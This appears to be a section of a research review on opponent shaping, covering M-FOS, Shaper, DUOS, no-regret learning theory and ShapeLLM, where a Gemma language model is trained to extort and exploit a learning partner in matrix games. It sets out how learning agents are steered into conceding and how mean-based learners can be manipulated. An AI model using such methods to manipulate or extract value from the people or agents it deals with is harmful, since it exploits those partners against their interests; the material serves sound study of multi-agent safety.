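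Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS learned zero-determinant extortion against a partner that had access to M-FOS's next policy and played the best reply to it. M-FOS averaged −0.71 per round, better than the −1 for mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. As far as Lu and colleagues know, M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover this strategy.

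A naive learner fared worse against M-FOS than against LOLA in the same experiments. It averaged −2.14 against M-FOS, which averaged −0.51, and −1.52 against LOLA, which averaged only −1.30 even though it had a perfect model of how the learner would update. The learner would have earned more against M-FOS by always defecting, which guarantees an average of at least −2 on this scale.

M-FOS began with tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner lost reward because it took only one small step after each episode, so it was always adjusting to a policy that M-FOS was about to stop using.

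M-FOS also exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. This confirmed Foerster and colleagues' suspicion that a wider search could exploit LOLA. But the result depended on training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidate policies. When Lu and colleagues instead trained M-FOS with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, both sides averaged about −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

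In these matrix games, M-FOS received its partner's exact policy after every episode, which is information few real co-players could get. In the Coin Game, it observed only what happened on the grid and still scored 44.26 to its partner's −24.62, while two ordinary learners scored 4.25 each.

### Memory within an episode and across episodes

In the Coin Game, M-FOS needs two networks, one to play and one to choose between episodes how to play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a single recurrent network called Shaper. The paper distinguishes two kinds of memory, history and context. *History* is what has happened so far in the current episode, which an agent needs in order to reward or punish its partner's recent moves. *Context* is what has happened over all the episodes so far. It shows how the partner's behaviour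 changes from one update to the next, and therefore how fast and in what direction the partner is learning.

Shaper gets both kinds from one internal memory, which its network carries from each episode into the next, through all of the partner's updates, and clears only when a new partner arrives. Shaper's weights change only at the end of a lifetime, as in ShapeLLM, Garcia Segura and colleagues' method for language models.

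Khan and colleagues tested what context adds by pairing Shaper with a partner that stopped learning after two episodes. After that, rewards could not change the partner's behaviour, and the best reply to its frozen policy was to defect. Shaper detected the change and switched to defection, averaging −0.8 per round to the partner's −2.0. A version without context kept playing as before and averaged −1.25 to −1.75.

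The two kinds of memory can also substitute for each other. In Matching Pennies with two-round episodes, Shaper won 0.5 points per round, but a version that began each episode with its memory cleared won nothing. With 100-round episodes, both versions won 0.5 points per round, because 100 rounds were enough to work out the partner's current policy from scratch. Clearing a co-player's memory between sessions therefore does not prevent steering if each session is long.

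In the main test on the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper played newly initialised naive learners over 100 episodes of 100 rounds. The payoffs were the same as in the LOLA experiments, with 0 for a player who defects on a cooperator and −3 for the cooperator. (Khan and colleagues' printed payoff table reverses these two figures, apparently by mistake, because they describe defecting on a cooperator as the profitable outcome.) The Good Shepherd in the table is an algorithm that trains one fixed policy without memory.

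| Player | Its average per round | Naive learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Another naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Shaper averages −0.1 and the learner −2.8, as would result if the learner cooperated in every round and Shaper in only a tenth of them. This is near-total exploitation, and it goes beyond what extortion alone can achieve. A player can get at least −2 per round by always defecting, and if it earns that much, the other player can average at most −0.5. Shaper's result therefore shows how far a particular kind of learner can be led to act against its own interests. A learner that occasionally checked how it would do by always defecting should lose much less.

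### What happens when the partner can adapt for longer

Khan and colleagues tested whether steering works only while the partner is still inexperienced. They used three larger games: the Coin Game and grid versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Matching Pennies. In the grid versions, players first collect two kinds of coins and then meet, and the mix of coins a player has collected sets its chance of playing each of the two moves. They let the naive learner go on adapting to an unchanged Shaper until the payoffs settled, for 5,000 episodes in the Coin Game and 1,000 in the grid versions. The table gives average payoffs per episode over 100 runs.

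| Game | Standard test: Shaper | Standard test: partner | Longer test: Shaper | Longer test: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 4.63 | −3.35 | 5.21 | −4.84 |
| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 22.44 | 21.49 | 21.94 | 22.40 |
| Matching Pennies on a grid | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

After thousands of extra episodes, Shaper's lead in the Coin Game grew from about 8 points to 10, and the partner lost more than before. In Matching Pennies, Shaper's small advantage did not change. In the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, Shaper went from about one point ahead to slightly behind, but both differences are within the normal variation between runs, so the two players were roughly level throughout.

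The joint gain in the prisoner's dilemma lasted, however. Two naive learners earned only 5.56 points each in that game, about a quarter of what Shaper and its partner earned. Shaper achieved this by picking up almost all the coins in the first 20 episodes, especially those that stood for defection. This left its partner with the coins for cooperation, and it learned to prefer them because they earned it some points. M-FOS also steered its partners towards cooperation in this game but scored less than they did, with 15.49 points to their 23.88.

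Two things weaken the test as evidence that steering lasts. In the two matrix games, the test's 1,000 episodes were only twice the 500 in a training lifetime. The published settings do not make the training length clear for the Coin Game. In that game, Khan and colleagues report, an experienced player could also grab the coins before a beginner reached them, so the beginner earned too little to learn anything. They changed the way players see the grid to reduce this problem. Even so, the Good Shepherd, which has no memory and cannot follow a partner's learning, did about as well as Shaper in the standard test, with 5.44 points to its partner's −4.17. Much of the advantage in that game may therefore come from playing well on the grid.

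### DUOS and a rule learned from experience

M-FOS and Shaper keep everything they know about steering inside the network that Lu or Khan and colleagues trained for a particular game. Lee and colleagues separated learning from playing. Their algorithm, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), consists of a small network that plays and a second network that tells it how to change. The second network is the update rule, and its own weights stay fixed once training is over. For the matrix games, a cycle goes as follows:

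1. The playing network plays an episode of 20 rounds with fixed chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes.
2. DUOS records how often each of these five situations occurred, how often the partner then cooperated, and what DUOS itself earned on average.
3. The update rule reads this record, along with DUOS's own payoff table, its current chances of cooperating and a memory of earlier episodes. It then raises or lowers each of the five chances.
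4. The playing network adopts the new chances for the next episode.

Like Shaper, DUOS works from its own experience, without access to the partner's policy, parameters, payoffs or learning rule. But DUOS starts every lifetime with a random policy, so whatever it learns about its partner comes from its own learning rule.

Lee and colleagues trained the rule over lifetimes of 100 episodes. They added random noise to the changes it made and reinforced the changes that led to higher payoffs later in the lifetime than in other lifetimes with the same starting policies. In the first stage, the partner was a copy of DUOS 40% of the time, a naive learner 40% of the time, and an agent that almost always cooperated or almost always defected the remaining 20%. The training did not directly reward DUOS for influencing its partner.

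DUOS learned to do so anyway in a prisoner's dilemma on the 5, 3, 1, 0 scale, where it played a naive learner for 50 episodes, or 1,000 rounds in total. At first, each cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of them and DUOS in only 16.4%. DUOS then earned 4.39 per round, slightly more than the 4.33 that even the greediest extortioner can only approach. The cooperation rates imply that the learner earned about 0.6 per round, although it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. Lee and colleagues attribute the learner's cooperation to DUOS's changing policy, because the learner cooperated far less in a replay against a fixed one.

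The learner received DUOS's exact policy after every episode, calculated precisely which change would raise its own payoff, and learned faster than any of the naive learners in DUOS's training. Its weakness was that it treated DUOS's policy as fixed while that policy was still changing.

The same tournament puts the older algorithms' results on a common scale. The table shows average payoffs per round over all 50 episodes.

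| Algorithm | What it uses about the partner | Its payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Observed moves | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | Exact policy in the last episode | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA (adapted version) | Observed moves, payoffs, assumed learning rule | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| Shaper | Observed moves | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA (with estimated policy) | Observed moves, payoffs, assumed learning rule | 2.90 | 2.60 |

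All five earned more than the naive learner, and four earned more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. LOLA, which looks one step ahead, earned the least of the five, and its partner earned more than the others' partners. DUOS did slightly better than M-FOS without knowing its partner's exact policy, so that knowledge was no great advantage. The ranking is less certain, because the study is a preprint under review, Lee and colleagues rebuilt or retrained the competing algorithms, and their version of Shaper fell slightly short of the target they had set for reproducing its published results.

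DUOS had the highest average of the nine entrants in the prisoner's dilemma, 2.18, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Most of its lead came from playing the weakest opponents. It came second in Matching Pennies, third in Chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in Stag Hunt. It had the best overall average of the four algorithms that played all five games.

In the Coin Game, the rule did not learn to steer its partner. The game has too many situations for the rule to make a separate adjustment for each, so Lee and colleagues allowed it only to strengthen or weaken an ordinary learning step. After training, the rule left that step almost unchanged.

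### When steering agents meet each other

DUOS treats a copy of itself differently from a naive learner. Two copies both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and in 99.8% towards the end. Copies from separate training runs, which had learned different rules, did about as well together. Training encouraged this because Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the pair's average payoff when DUOS played itself. Lu and colleagues also had to design their training to produce cooperation. They first trained M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Two M-FOS agents then averaged −1.01, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation on their scale.

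Different steering algorithms often do badly against each other, especially in Chicken. In Lee and colleagues' version, two players who swerve get 3 each, a player who goes straight against a swerver gets 4 while the swerver gets 1, and both get 0 if they crash. M-FOS and Shaper had trained only against naive learners, which give way. Each earned about 3.9 per round against such a learner, which earned 0.98. When they played each other, M-FOS earned 0.06 and Shaper 0.26. DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma and did not give way either. It earned 0.11 to M-FOS's 0.30, and 0.07 to Shaper's 0.27. These payoffs imply that all three pairs crashed in more than nine rounds out of ten.

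These are cases of escalation. DUOS begins each lifetime with a random policy that swerves about half the time, so it must have started swerving less early on to crash so often over the whole lifetime. The naive learner, which gave in to M-FOS, earned about nine times as much against it as DUOS, which did not. Lu and colleagues had seen the same pattern with LOLA, in a version of Chicken where a crash scores −100 and every other outcome scores between −1 and 1. After a single update against most random policies, LOLA went straight with high probability to make its partner swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 per round.

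A rule that gives in can be exploited. Lee and colleagues also trained a DUOS rule on Chicken itself, and it learned to swerve when its opponent went straight. Against M-FOS it earned 0.98 instead of 0.11, and its tournament average rose from 1.81 to 2.11 (with Shaper left out of the field). However, M-FOS now earned 3.87 per round against it. An opponent that Lee and colleagues trained to exploit the rule earned 0.89 points per round more than tit-for-tat would have earned against it. Against the rule that refused to swerve, the gain was only 0.02. The training had replaced a tendency to escalate with a tendency to concede, and an average score would have shown only the improvement.

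### Training against exploiters

An algorithm that steers its partners by adapting to them can also be steered by them. Lee and colleagues tried to make DUOS harder to exploit by adding a second training stage. In each of six rounds, they held DUOS's update rule fixed and trained a new opponent, an *exploiter*, to earn as much as possible from it over a lifetime. They then trained the rule further against a mixture of exploiters from all rounds so far, copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Unlike ordinary partners, the exploiters had the advantage of seeing DUOS's current policy before choosing their own.

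To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained a fresh exploiter against the finished rule and compared its payoff with what a standard strategy would earn in its place. In Matching Pennies, where each round is worth one point, the standard strategy is to choose heads or tails at random. A player who does this cannot be exploited, so any gain for the exploiter comes from DUOS's attempts to adapt. The second stage of training cut the exploiter's gain from 0.376 to 0.144 points per round, with a drop in all ten runs. DUOS also went from winning three of its six Matching Pennies tournament pairings to winning all six.

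There was no such clear improvement in the prisoner's dilemma. The exploiter's gain over tit-for-tat fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but it fell in only three of five runs, and the difference was well within the range of chance. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues chose the mixture of exploiters by scoring each one on how much it reduced DUOS's payoff. In Matching Pennies this reduction equals the exploiter's gain, but in the prisoner's dilemma an opponent can do DUOS a lot of harm without gaining much itself.

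## How much a co-player can extract from a learning agent

Lee and colleagues' exploiters show how much one opponent can take from an agent, but a better exploiter might take more. Game theory gives limits that hold for every co-player, as long as the agent's learning algorithm meets certain conditions. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved most of the basic results in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019).

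### The value of committing first

The limits on what a co-player can extract are measured against the *Stackelberg value*, what a player earns by committing to a strategy first when the other player best-responds. The player can commit to a random mix of moves, in which case the other player knows the probabilities but not which move will be drawn. The game below is from *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025), with the paper's small constant set to 0.1. Each cell lists the co-player's payoff first.

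| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Co-player plays Up | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Co-player plays Down | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

Down gives the co-player a higher payoff whatever the agent does. If the agent expects Down, it plays Right, and the co-player gets 0.1 while the agent gets 1. If the co-player instead commits to playing Down with probability p, the agent expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so Left is a best reply as long as p is no more than 0.5. The co-player gets p when the agent plays Left, so its Stackelberg value is 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the agent is indifferent, and the definition assumes that it chooses the action that is better for the co-player. The commitment raises the co-player's payoff from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers the agent's from 1 to 0.5.

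### External regret and swap regret

Let aₜ be the co-player's move in round t, bₜ the agent's move, and u the agent's payoff. The agent's *external regret* is the extra payoff it would have had from the best single action, with the co-player's moves held fixed:

external regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose expected external regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the co-player does. One no-regret algorithm is *exponential weights*, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. Hartline's (2026) review, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives an upper bound of 2√(ln k / T) on the algorithm's average regret, for k actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. For two actions, the bound is 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000.

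*Swap regret* is stricter than external regret. It is the total the agent would have gained by replacing each action, in all the rounds where it played that action, with the single best action for those rounds. An agent with no swap regret also has no external regret, because replacing every action with the same one is a permitted swap.

External regret holds the co-player's moves fixed. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against fixed moves always earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating, so a no-regret learner must defect in nearly every round, even against tit-for-tat. An agent that cooperates fully with the factor-3 extortioner averages 1.91 points per round, the most it can get. Its external regret is still 1.64 per round, because defection would have averaged 3.55 against the same moves. The extortioner would have responded to defection with different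 moves, which another measure, policy regret, takes into account.

The limits therefore depend on what counts as an action. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the Stackelberg value is 1, because defection is the best reply to any commitment. If players instead commit to a rule for playing a long match, extortion becomes possible and the value rises to about 4.33, which the greediest extortioner approaches.

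### What a co-player can secure

Deng and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a co-player can get an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, if the match is long enough. The co-player only has to play the same mixed strategy every round, chosen so that the reply it wants is the agent's best reply by a clear margin.

In the game above, suppose the co-player plays Down with probability 0.45. Left then earns the agent 0.55 on average and Right earns it 0.45, so each round of Right adds 0.1 to the agent's expected regret. If the agent's total expected regret is at most R, it plays Right in at most 10R rounds on average. Since R grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the share of rounds in which the agent plays Right becomes negligible as the match gets longer. The co-player does not need to watch the agent or know which no-regret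 algorithm it uses.

The theorem requires that the agent have no *weakly dominated* action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions equals or beats whatever the co-player does. A co-player that wanted the agent to take such an action might have no way to make the agent strictly prefer it.

A larger margin leads to fewer wrong replies but a lower payoff from each right one. Combining this argument with Hartline's bound gives the average payoff a co-player can guarantee itself in this game against exponential weights.

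| Rounds | Best probability of Down | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The co-player may well earn more than these worst-case figures. But over 20 rounds, the guarantee is below the 0.1 it could get by always playing Down. In the longer matches, halving the gap between the guarantee and 0.5 takes about 16 times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can do much better against no-regret learners in general.

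### Where the Stackelberg value is the limit

Deng and colleagues found three cases in which the co-player cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

In a constant-sum game such as Matching Pennies, the two payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret learner earns at least about as much as the best single move would have earned against the co-player's overall mix of moves. The co-player gets the rest, which is at most about what it would have earned by committing to that mix.

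In Matching Pennies, the limit on what a co-player can extract from a no-regret learner is zero. Khan and colleagues' Shaper nevertheless won 0.5 points per round from a naive learner. Always playing one of the two moves would at least have broken even, so the learner's regret was at least 0.5 points per round and the limit did not apply to it.

Against an agent with no swap regret, the limit holds in every game. Unless the agent played an action only rarely, that action must be close to a best reply to the co-player's mix of moves in the rounds where the agent played it. Otherwise, the agent would have gained by swapping it for another action throughout those rounds. The co-player therefore earned little or nothing more in those rounds than it could have by committing to that mix. This applies to each of the agent's actions, and so to the whole match.

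An agent with only two actions, Left and Right, has this protection if it has no external regret. It could have replaced both actions with Left, replaced both with Right, or exchanged the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two replacements, so if neither of those gains anything, the exchange doesn't either.

### How three actions can cost the agent more

With three or more actions, an agent can have no external regret and still give the co-player more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove this for *mean-based* learners, which almost always choose an action that would have earned the highest total payoff so far, or close to it. Formally, in a match of T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT below another's. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as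 T grows. Exponential weights and other widely used no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

The table gives their example, with 0.1 in place of a number that shrinks as the match gets longer. The co-player's payoff again comes first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The co-player gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the agent plays Right. No fixed mix of actions gives it a positive average payoff. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best reply is Mid, and the co-player gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 if the agent plays Right and exactly 0 if the agent plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

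The co-player can do better by changing its move halfway through the match. Suppose the match lasts 1,000 rounds and the agent always plays the action that would have earned the most if played in every round so far. The co-player plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Agent's next choice | Co-player's payoff from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
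| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right (after a tie) | 2 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (match over) | |

In rounds 1 to 500, the co-player plays Top, so Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls far behind. The agent plays Left and earns 0.1 per round, while the co-player earns nothing.

The co-player switches to Bottom for rounds 501 to 550. Left now loses a point per round, but the agent keeps playing it until its lead of 50 is gone.

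**Rounds 551 to 1,000.** Right has the highest total, at 0 points. Mid would now earn the agent 1 point per round, but it would take the whole second half to recover the 500 points Mid lost in the first. The agent therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the co-player earns 2 points in each.

The co-player finishes with about 900 points, or 0.9 per round. The agent finishes with 0, having gained 50 points and lost them again. Its external regret is also 0, because always playing Left would have earned −450 and always playing Mid or always playing Right would have earned 0. Its swap regret is about 450, since it would have gained that much by playing Mid whenever it played Right.

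Real mean-based algorithms choose partly at random and switch actions more gradually. Deng and colleagues show that, as the match gets longer, the share of rounds in which this hurts the co-player shrinks toward zero and the co-player's average payoff approaches 1. The same plan works against every mean-based learner, and the co-player can choose it in advance.

They also describe the co-player's best plan in general. A mean-based agent's next move depends almost entirely on the running totals of its actions, and each move by the co-player shifts those totals in a known way. Finding the best plan is therefore like finding a route through a space with one dimension per action. They leave open how to compute that route.

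Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, calculate the most that a co-player could get from any no-regret learner. They find the frequencies of joint moves that give the co-player the highest average payoff, provided that no single action would have earned the agent more than it got. In the three-action game above, this maximum is about 1.05 per round, and the two-phase plan comes close to it.

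Brown and colleagues prove that some no-regret learner lets the co-player get this maximum in every game, but the learner has to be specially built. It follows a schedule that favours the co-player and switches to an ordinary algorithm if the co-player departs from the schedule too often. In some games, no co-player can get as much from a mean-based learner.

### Which learners are open to manipulation

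Hartline calls a learning algorithm *manipulable* if, in some game, a co-player can earn more than the Stackelberg value by a margin that does not shrink to zero. Mean-based no-regret learners are manipulable, but learners with no swap regret are not.

Hartline explains that a learner with no swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. In the three-action game, the learner's record for Right is empty when it first switches to Right. After one round, the record shows that Mid would have earned 1 and Right earned 0, so the learner moves on to Mid and the co-player starts losing 2 points per round.

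Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each action and combines their recommendations. With k actions and T rounds, Hartline's bound on average swap regret is 2√(k ln k / T), so the agent needs k times as many rounds to guarantee a given level of swap regret as it would for the same level of external regret.

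This protection can take a long time to have any effect. Hartline gives a game like the following one, in which the Stackelberg value is again 0.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The agent's best response to Up is Right, but playing Left lowers its payoff by only 0.01. An agent with an average swap regret of 0.01 could therefore play Left in every round and give the co-player a full point each time. If the agent's algorithm is designed for payoffs of up to 1, Hartline's bound stays above 0.01 until about round 55,000. The guarantee limits the agent's loss, which may be much smaller than the co-player's gain.

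A co-player can still steer a non-manipulable agent far enough to earn the Stackelberg value, which halves the agent's payoff in the Up–Down game at the start of this section. Co-players will often have a reason to do this. Brown and colleagues consider games in which, for every pair of definite moves, at least one player would gain by changing its move alone. If both players use no-swap-regret algorithms in such a game, at least one of them would earn more by switching to its best commitment, with rare exceptions that include zero-sum games.

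### When the co-player does not know the agent's payoffs

Zhang and colleagues prove that steering can be impossible for a co-player that does not know the agent's payoffs or learning rule. They use the Up–Down game and a variant in which the agent always prefers Right. In the variant, Right earns the agent 0.1 against Up and 1 against Down, and Left earns it nothing. The co-player has the same payoffs in both games and doesn't know which one it is playing.

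In the variant where the agent always prefers Right, the co-player's best choice is Down in every round, which earns it 0.1 each time. Any co-player that does well in the variant must therefore play Down almost always. Now suppose the agent has the original game's payoffs but still plays Right in every round. The co-player sees the same play as in the variant, so it keeps playing Down and earns 0.1 instead of 0.5. The agent earns nearly 1 per round and has almost no regret, because Right is its best reply to Down. To remain a no-regret learner against other co-players, the agent switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the co-player plays Up too often.

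The result rules out a steering method that works on every no-regret learner in every game. It does not show that ordinary learners are hard to steer, because Zhang and colleagues design the agent to defeat one particular co-player. The agent's limit on how often it tolerates Up depends on how much that co-player experiments.

They also show that the co-player doesn't need the agent's exact payoffs. It is enough to know where the agent's best reply changes as the co-player's mix changes, which in the Up–Down game is at a 0.5 probability of Down. If the co-player can estimate these boundaries well enough in a negligible share of the match, it can commit to a mix just on the favourable side of one, and its average payoff will approach the Stackelberg value.

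With some learners, a co-player can locate these boundaries by watching how the learner updates. Suppose an agent has two actions and always shifts toward whichever was the better reply to the co-player's last mix. The co-player can play the mix at the midpoint of the range where the boundary could lie, and the direction of the agent's shift rules out half the range. Ten such tests narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

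Zhang and colleagues give a second method for agents that use stochastic mirror ascent, a family of gradient-based update rules. A co-player that knows the rule and its step sizes can infer the payoffs from changes in the agent's strategy, averaging over many rounds to remove noise. In their model, the co-player sees the agent's exact move probabilities in each round, but a real co-player would usually see only the agent's moves.

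Brown and colleagues studied how long this kind of learning takes. They constructed games in which the agent has cautious actions that do fairly well against many of the co-player's moves but give the co-player no payoff. A mean-based agent plays these actions until one of the co-player's moves dominates its record of past play. To see the agent's best reply to a different move, the co-player has to play that move long enough to outweigh all its earlier ones.

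The length of the match therefore grows by a constant factor with each move the co-player tests. If that factor were two, testing 20 moves would take about a million rounds. Against an agent with no swap regret, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of moves. A mean-based agent can thus be easier to exploit than a no-swap-regret agent when the co-player knows its payoffs, but a co-player that doesn't know them can take much longer to learn them.

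Brown and colleagues also prove that a co-player can eventually learn a nearly optimal commitment against any learner that keeps its regret low throughout the match, provided that no best reply in the game is too rare to find. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result because their agent has low regret only by the end of a match of known length. That agent can ignore the co-player's early experiments, even when they would otherwise be long enough to reveal its payoffs.

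### Assumptions that language-model agents are not known to meet

These theorems are about idealised learners, and it is not known whether language-model agents meet their assumptions. The most important assumption is that the agent has no regret whatever moves its opponent plays. Hartline shows that no deterministic algorithm can achieve this, because an opponent that predicts the algorithm's moves can respond so that each move is the wrong one. A language-model agent that always gives the same reply to the same history therefore cannot be a no-regret learner.

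Random choice alone is not enough either. Garcia Segura and colleagues' steering agent exploited a language-model learner almost completely in the prisoner's dilemma. In nearly every round, the learner would have earned one more point by defecting, so its regret was large throughout the experiment. The upper limits do not apply to an agent like this, and a co-player may get more than the Stackelberg value from it. A co-player is not guaranteed that value from every agent, though, because an agent that ignores its partner's moves may never settle on the reply the co-player wants.

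The theorems also assume that the agent chooses from a finite list of actions with fixed payoffs and learns from those payoffs after each round. An agent that negotiates in free text has no such list, may never receive a score, and may have aims that change with the conversation. Negotiations often involve private information and several moves in sequence. Hartline notes that in games with either feature, an agent with no swap regret can still be manipulated.

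Another assumption is that the match is long. For two actions and 20 rounds, Hartline's bound on average regret is 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rules out very little. An agent that loses its memory between sessions may never accumulate enough rounds for the limits to become useful.

Most of the results are for a single learning agent. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that a co-player facing two no-regret learners may get less than the Stackelberg value. In one example, the agents can coordinate on either of two outcomes that are equally good for them. The co-player would get 1 from one outcome and 0 from the other, and the agents may settle permanently on the one that gives it 0.

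In another of D'Andrea's examples, the agents cycle through three outcomes and the co-player averages −1/3, although its Stackelberg value is 0 even if the agents choose the equilibrium that is worst for it. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for agents with no *internal regret*, meaning they could not have gained by replacing any one action with another throughout. In some patterns of joint play, no agent gains from such a replacement. The co-player can get nearly what its best commitment would earn if the agents settled on whichever of those patterns is worst for it.

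## Steering language models through their training and their context

Because these theorems may not apply to language models, evidence about steering such models has to come from experiments, and there are only a few so far. Researchers have steered a small language model through its weight updates, and have extorted simpler networks through the match history those networks took as input. They have also used opponent shaping to train language models that reward cooperation and punish greed.

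### ShapeLLM: steering through weight updates

ShapeLLM, which Garcia Segura and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, applies the approach of M-FOS and Shaper to language models. It replaces Shaper's recurrent memory with text in the steering agent's prompt.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. Garcia Segura and colleagues had them play the five episodes of 20 rounds described earlier, and updated the partner after each episode but the steering agent only at the end. The partner's prompt contained the payoffs and the outcome of the previous round. The steering agent's prompt also contained its running tally, in the form "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". Each player replied with a single letter for its move.

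Both players learned with PPO. The steering agent had no access to the partner's weights or learning rule and could detect the partner's updates only through their effect on the outcomes. After training, each pair played 100 test games of 20 rounds. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Steering agent | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
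| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners settled on mutual defection. A steering agent's partner ended up cooperating in nearly every round, while the steering agent itself cooperated in only about one in 30. The steering agent's score, like Shaper's, exceeds the most that extortion alone can achieve, which is 3.67 points per round on this scale.

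The steering agent reached this outcome in three phases. It started training with a high rate of cooperation and cut it sharply. It then held the rate at a level that kept its partner cooperating. Finally, it gradually reduced its cooperation until the partner received almost nothing. In Chicken, it stopped swerving early in training, which left the partner to give way. The 2.00 for naive learners in that game is an average over runs in which one learner got 3 points and the other got 1.

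### Was the partner steered or merely exploited?

The partner in the prisoner's dilemma would have earned more by defecting. Perhaps it did not switch because it had almost stopped trying defection, and a learner that rarely tries a move gets little evidence of what the move earns.

In a variation on the experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the two moves in reverse order in the prompt. Both players then cooperated in about 99% of rounds at the start of training, and in some runs neither player's behaviour changed at all. The researchers next added a training bonus for varied moves, which the paper lists among the steering agent's settings. The steering agent then earned 3.99 per round, while its partner earned 0.02. Because the partner had cooperated from the start, its losses may reflect exploitation rather than steering.

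A partner that often defected at first gives better evidence. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that the letters used for the two moves affected how the model initially played. With H for cooperation and K for defection, its chance of cooperating was 60% in the opening round and 68% after mutual defection. With I and X, the figures were 12% and 24%. The researchers trained a new steering agent against each version of the partner. The I-and-X partner ended up earning 0.07 per round while the steering agent earned 3.98, so the partner had learned to concede, cooperating almost all the time with an agent that gave it almost nothing back. The steering agent had to keep cooperating for longer with this partner than with more cooperative ones before it could exploit the partner.

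The outcome was less extreme when the prompt set out the payoffs as a table, with the steering agent earning 3.50 and its partner 0.53. Garcia Segura and colleagues suspect that the new layout changed the steering agent's own initial play. Longer test games made no difference. Over 100 rounds, the steering agents in the original pairs earned 3.97 and their partners 0.09.

The steering agent had more information than its partner, and training rewarded it over a longer horizon. To check whether the extra information alone explained its success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes that reset after each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learners still ended up with 1.00, and in Matching Pennies neither gained an advantage.

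In Chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 and the other learner 1.38. However, in 40% of rounds at the start of training, the better-informed learner was already going straight while the other swerved. After the experimenters changed the letters for the other player's moves, the better-informed learner swerved while its opponent went straight in 46% of the first rounds, and it ended up scoring 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00. A ShapeLLM agent scored 2.99 against a partner with the same letters.

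Counts within an episode are therefore not enough for steering. The steering agent had both a memory of earlier episodes and a longer reward horizon, so the experiment does not show which of the two explains its success.

### Steering toward a shared gain

Both players gained in Stag Hunt and also in a prisoner's dilemma that Garcia Segura and colleagues changed so that mutual cooperation gave the steering agent 6 points instead of 3. The partner's payoffs stayed the same, so it could still gain in any round by defecting. Every run ended in mutual cooperation. The steering agent earned 5.88 points per round and its partner earned 2.86, whereas two naive learners in that game earned 1.00 each.

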